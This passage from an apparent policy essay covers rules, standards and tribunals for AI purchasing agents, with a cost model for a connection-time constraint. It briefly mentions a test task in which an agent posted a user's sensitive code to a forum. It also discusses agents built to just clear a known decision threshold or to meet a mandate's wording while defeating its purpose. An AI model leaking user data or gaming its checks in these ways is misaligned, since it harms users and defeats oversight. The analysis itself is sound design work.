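Disclosure is the hardest action to correct later. In the test task where an agent posted a user's sensitive code to a forum, a moderator could delete the post, but not the copies that readers had already made.

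## How much to specify in advance and how much to leave to later judgment

When nobody can undo an action, a limit written in advance is worth more than a ruling afterward. A user who never wants an agent to post code in public should put that in the mandate. But nobody can think of every limit in advance. The traveler, for example, didn't think of connection times.

Designers could keep adding constraints until they close the gap between the check and the ruling, or they could have software test whatever is easy to write down and leave the rest to tribunals. Research on laws and contracts mostly supports the second approach, except for mistakes that keep recurring.

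### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a precise command, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, a rule, and a vague one, such as a ban on driving too fast, a standard. For flights, "at least 90 minutes to connect" is a rule, and "enough time to connect" is a standard.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when someone decides what they require. A rule-maker decides before anyone acts, while an adjudicator applying a standard decides afterward. Writing a rule usually takes more work than writing a standard, because the rule-maker has to settle the details. Standards are usually harder to use, because people must work out what a standard requires before they act, and an adjudicator must do so again if there is a dispute.

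A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work to apply each time, so the choice depends largely on how often the situation arises. Agents book connecting flights constantly, which favors a rule. Few people will ever ask an agent to charter a boat for scattering ashes, so writing detailed constraints for that task would waste effort.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to what they plan to do. AI agents may narrow this advantage of rules over standards, since an agent can read a standard and dozens of rulings on it in seconds, while a traveler would need a lawyer. The agent still has to apply the standard correctly, and models have been much better at following explicit authority than at interpreting vague requests.

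A rule written in advance doesn't have to be simple. If the 90-minute minimum blocks a good ticket for someone with only a backpack, the problem may be that the rule is too simple, not that it was written in advance. The airlines could replace it with a table that sets a different minimum for each airport, with less time for passengers who have no checked bag.

### Drafting costs and litigation costs

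Scott and Triantis apply similar reasoning to contracts in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006). Companies can spend money on drafting a precise contract, or sign a vaguer one and risk spending more on litigation. Drafting costs money for every possibility the contract covers, including those that never happen, whereas companies pay to litigate only if a dispute arises and they don't settle it first.

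A court can rarely observe directly whether someone kept a promise, so it relies on proxies, which are facts that stand in for that answer. The parties can name the proxy in the contract, for example by requiring a part that weighs ten pounds, or they can require a part of "merchantable" quality and leave the court to decide how much weight, color or finish matters. The parties know more about their business when they sign, but the court later knows what happened.

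In one case that Scott and Triantis discuss, the brewer Falstaff bought a rival's distribution network and promised its "best efforts" to keep sales of the rival's beer high. When the seller sued, the judge compared Falstaff's sales with those of two similar brewers. The parties had not needed to choose that comparison when they signed the contract. In another case, Eastern Air Lines and Gulf Oil tied the price of jet fuel to a published oil price. Government regulation later stopped the published price from tracking the market, and the court declined to choose a substitute. Scott and Triantis suggest that the parties could have added "any other appropriate index" to the contract.

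Vague terms are common even in the contracts of companies that can afford good lawyers. Of 24,965 contracts in one database, 17% contained the phrase "best efforts" and 53% contained the word "reasonable."

Litigation can be worth its cost even when courts make mistakes. Scott and Triantis imagine a product that is worth $400 more to the buyer with a premium finish, which costs the seller $200 more to make. A seller held liable for using the ordinary finish owes $400 in damages. Suppose the court holds sellers who use the ordinary finish liable 75% of the time, and wrongly does the same to sellers who use the premium finish less than 25% of the time. A seller can then expect to pay $300 in damages on average with the ordinary finish and less than $100 with the premium one. That saving is more than the extra $200 the premium finish costs, so the seller uses it. By the same reasoning, a tribunal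 that misjudges some purchases can still push suppliers to build more careful agents, as long as it rules against bad purchases much more often than good ones.

Scott and Triantis also argue that courts should treat a contract with only precise terms as an instruction to apply those terms literally, because commercial parties can easily add a standard. This argument would hurt the traveler, since the mandate, read literally, authorized the Miami ticket.

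This argument is much weaker for a mandate than for a contract between companies, because the traveler had no practical way to add a standard. AP2 defines only eight payment constraints and two order constraints, and none of them covers whether a product suits its purpose, although AP2's documentation describes the open checkout mandate as capturing the user's "constraints and goals." If the traveler had invented a constraint such as "suitable connection," a verifier would have rejected it.

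The supplier's terms of service would be a better place for a standard, such as a promise that its agent will buy only tickets that a reasonable traveler could use. A tribunal could apply that promise even though software would not. The wording would need care, because courts often limit a general phrase to things like the examples listed with it. Scott and Triantis cite a lease that let the landlord end it "for good cause," followed by a list that included unpaid rent and serious damage. The court held that keeping a dog was not good cause, even though the lease prohibited it. A promise to avoid "unsuitable tickets, such as those for the wrong date" might similarly fail to cover a ticket with a short connection unless the supplier added "including but not limited to."

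### A minimum connection time for every mandate

An invented example shows when a new constraint is worth its cost. Suppose it would cost airlines and agent companies $210,000 to define a 90-minute minimum connection time and build it into their software. Every flight mandate would then include that minimum.

Without the constraint, 1% of bookings have a shorter connection. As in the earlier example, the alternative is an $860 ticket with three hours in Miami. Of the travelers with short connections, 20% would object, and the cheaper ticket leaves them $200 worse off. The other 80% are glad to save $80. Half of those who object start a dispute, and each dispute costs the people involved a total of $300.

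For every 10,000 bookings, the constraint would have these effects:

- It would prevent 20 unwanted bookings, saving $4,000.
- It would prevent 10 disputes, saving $3,000.
- It would block 80 bookings that travelers wanted, costing them $6,400.

The net gain is $600, or 6 cents per booking, so the constraint pays for itself after 3.5 million bookings. Someone who forgot to count the blocked bookings would calculate a gain of 70 cents per booking and expect to break even after 300,000.

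In general, the break-even number of bookings is:

*F* ÷ (*q* × [*p* × (*L* + *d* × *D*) − (1 − *p*) × *B*])

Here *F* is the initial cost, *q* is the share of bookings with a short connection, and *p* is the share of travelers on those bookings who would object. *L* is the loss to a traveler who objects, *d* is the chance that this traveler starts a dispute, and *D* is the cost of the dispute. *B* is the cost of blocking a booking that the traveler wanted.

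| Affected travelers who would object | Break-even if nobody counts the blocked good bookings | True break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600,000 bookings | Never |
| 20% | 300,000 bookings | 3.5 million bookings |
| 50% | 120,000 bookings | About 156,000 bookings |
| 80% | 75,000 bookings | About 80,000 bookings |

If fewer than about 19% of the affected travelers would object, the constraint does more harm than good, and more bookings increase the loss. The fact that a situation is common is therefore a reason to write a rule for it only if the rule would be right often enough.

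The result also depends on the minimum connection time the drafters choose. A 20-minute minimum would block mostly tickets that nobody wants. The drafters should stop raising the minimum once fewer than 19% of travelers would object to the next tickets it would block. If the software asked the traveler about a short connection instead of blocking it, at a cost of $5 each time, the break-even would fall to about 323,000 bookings, provided travelers read the question.

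The gain of 6 cents is so small that it would disappear if each traveler spent 11 seconds reading about the new constraint and their time was worth $20 an hour.

The companies would pay the $210,000, but travelers would receive much of the benefit. Companies may therefore neglect a constraint that is worthwhile overall, unless rulings make them pay for the mistakes it would prevent. Rulings also help drafters see which problems are common enough to justify a constraint, as a thousand disputes over short connections would show, whereas a single dispute could be bad luck.

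### How the vocabulary of constraints grows

Even a price limit is easy to define badly. AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition is 100.50. A programmer who followed the example might read every limit as dollars. The gold sneaker mandate, whose $200 limit is written as 20000, would then allow the agent to spend $20,000.

Borthwick and Msebenzi's proposal to add constraints on outside conditions shows how much work a larger vocabulary takes. Their motivating example is an agent with a valid mandate to buy shares on an exchange that has halted trading. They call the purchase "unauthorized in the real world" because outside conditions changed, not because the principal's wishes were misread.

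Under the proposal, the mandate would name an outside organization that can report whether the exchange is open, and would set a maximum age for its report. Just before the purchase, the verifier would fetch a signed report and check its signature and timestamp. If the exchange was closed, the verifier would refuse the purchase, whatever the price.

The first version of the proposal, from May 2026, worked only with Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. The August version would work with any mandate format that meets four conditions, including that verifiers reject constraints they do not recognize and check the rest before an action becomes irreversible. Anyone could propose a new type of constraint, but it would have to meet seven requirements before an expert could approve it. For example, the proposer must explain how verifiers find the outside organization's public key and provide a procedure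 that always ends in "satisfied" or "violated." The draft refers to two types so far, one for whether a market is open and one for the state of a digital wallet. Borthwick has disclosed a patent that covers the technique behind the wallet check.

New types would also spread slowly, since a traveler who adopted one early might find that most airlines' software rejected the mandate.

Several things would still escape the larger vocabulary:

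- **Preferences that involve a trade-off.** Borthwick and Msebenzi accept only constraints whose failure always stops the purchase. A traveler who would take a 60-minute connection to save $300, but not to save $120, could not express this as two separate constraints.
- **Changes after the report.** An exchange can close a second after the organization signs its report. The age limit narrows this gap without closing it. For a flight three weeks away, a report on today's line at passport control would be almost useless.
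- **Mistakes by the organization.** The procedure has no result for "the source is malfunctioning." The draft recommends that verifiers be able to stop trusting a source temporarily and report why.
- **A mandate that misstates the request.** Borthwick and Msebenzi leave it outside their scope whether the company that wrote the mandate recorded what the user wanted.

### When agents can read the rulings

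A division of labor would be easier to maintain if agents considered only their instructions and tribunals only their own rules. *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (Dan-Cohen, 1984) examines this idea in criminal law. It distinguishes conduct rules, which guide the public's behavior ("do not steal"), from decision rules, which guide officials' responses ("punish anyone convicted of stealing"). One sentence can serve both purposes, as the traveler's $900 limit does by setting both what the agent may spend and what the verifier should block.

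Dan-Cohen imagines a world in which the public and officials live in separate soundproof rooms, a condition he calls "acoustic separation." Lawmakers could then give each group a different message. His main example is duress. Lawmakers may want to tell people never to commit a crime, even under threat, but may also think it unfair to punish someone who gave in to a threat that most people could not have resisted. With acoustic separation, they could tell the public that duress is no excuse while telling judges to accept it as a defense. In the real world, people may hear about the defense and resist threats less firmly.

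Real societies have only partial separation between what officials and the public hear, because some messages reach officials more reliably. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) describes how legal language could help separate the two audiences. A court could announce that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then excuse an ignorant defendant in technical terms that only lawyers understand. Dan-Cohen explains how such separation can work but does not endorse it.

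Suppose tribunals wanted agents to avoid booking any doubtful connection, but thought it unfair to make suppliers pay for close calls. If the tribunals' rule could be kept secret from developers, agents could be told, "Do not book a connection that the traveler might miss," while tribunals were told, "Excuse the supplier if at least 70% of passengers make the connection." But developers who knew the second rule could let their agents book any connection that 71% of passengers make.

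Technical language would not keep that rule from an AI agent, which can read a legal opinion as easily as plain language. Secrecy would not work well either because, as Dan-Cohen notes, people might guess decision rules from patterns in the outcomes, even if officials never explained their reasons. A supplier that had been through thousands of private arbitrations could do this, but a traveler with one dispute could not, so secrecy would mostly keep travelers uninformed, and they are the people the rulings should protect.

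Tribunals therefore need decision rules that still work when agents try to predict them. The ordinary test of actual authority does this better than the 70% cutoff. To predict what a reasonable person would have thought the traveler wanted, an agent has to think about what the traveler wanted, which it should do anyway.

An agent could also learn how rarely travelers complain. If only a quarter of unwanted purchases led to a successful claim, a supplier would expect to pay for only a quarter of the losses it caused, and might find carelessness profitable. A simpler claims process, or damages greater than the traveler's loss, would reduce that incentive, but hiding the legal test would not.

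### Should a passed check be final?

Lawmakers could avoid these difficulties by making a passed check final, so that no tribunal could later hold the purchase unauthorized. This would depart from ordinary contract law, in which courts start with a contract's formal terms but can override them when they fail to achieve the parties' purposes (Kraus and Scott, 2009, *Contract Design and the Structure of Contractual Intent*).

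Merchants would benefit most from finality. An airline that has flown the traveler needs to know it can keep the fare. If later rulings reversed 1% of its $780 sales, it would have to charge every traveler about $8 more. The majority in *Quoine v. B2C2* was similarly concerned with certainty when it upheld the trades. But protecting the airline does not require protecting the agent's supplier, which could repay the traveler without undoing the sale.

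Suppliers, too, would value knowing within milliseconds that a purchase would stand, instead of waiting weeks for a ruling. But a later review does not delay the purchase, and most purchases never lead to a dispute. Finality would also shift work from litigation to drafting. Every traveler would have to think about connection times, airport changes and visa rules before signing, even though most agents would have chosen a sensible ticket anyway. Travelers who didn't have time for this would bear the loss if their agent chose badly.

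The main objection to finality is that agents and sellers could satisfy the wording of a mandate while defeating its purpose. Scott and Triantis illustrate the problem with baseball. Teams rarely pay players for each home run, because a player might then try for home runs when the team needed something else. Bonuses more often depend on broader judgments, such as whether the player makes the All-Star team. An airline that knew a check was final could include "one checked bag" in a fare but limit it to ten pounds. An agent whose supplier earns commissions could pick the worst ticket that passed the check. A standard makes this harder because nobody knows which feature of the ticket a tribunal will examine, so selling a good ticket is often easier than preparing a defense for every possible complaint about a bad one.

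Defenders of finality can reply that standards also invite abuse by buyers, since a traveler who regrets a purchase can nearly always find something unsuitable about it. This danger is real, although a rebuttable presumption would defeat many false claims. Defenders can also argue that drafters could respond to each seller's trick with a new constraint. That argument is less convincing because an airline can change its baggage terms in an afternoon, whereas a constraint requiring a minimum baggage weight allowance would need a definition, a review and new software at every airline. It would also block some cheap tickets that travelers with small bags would have been happy to buy.
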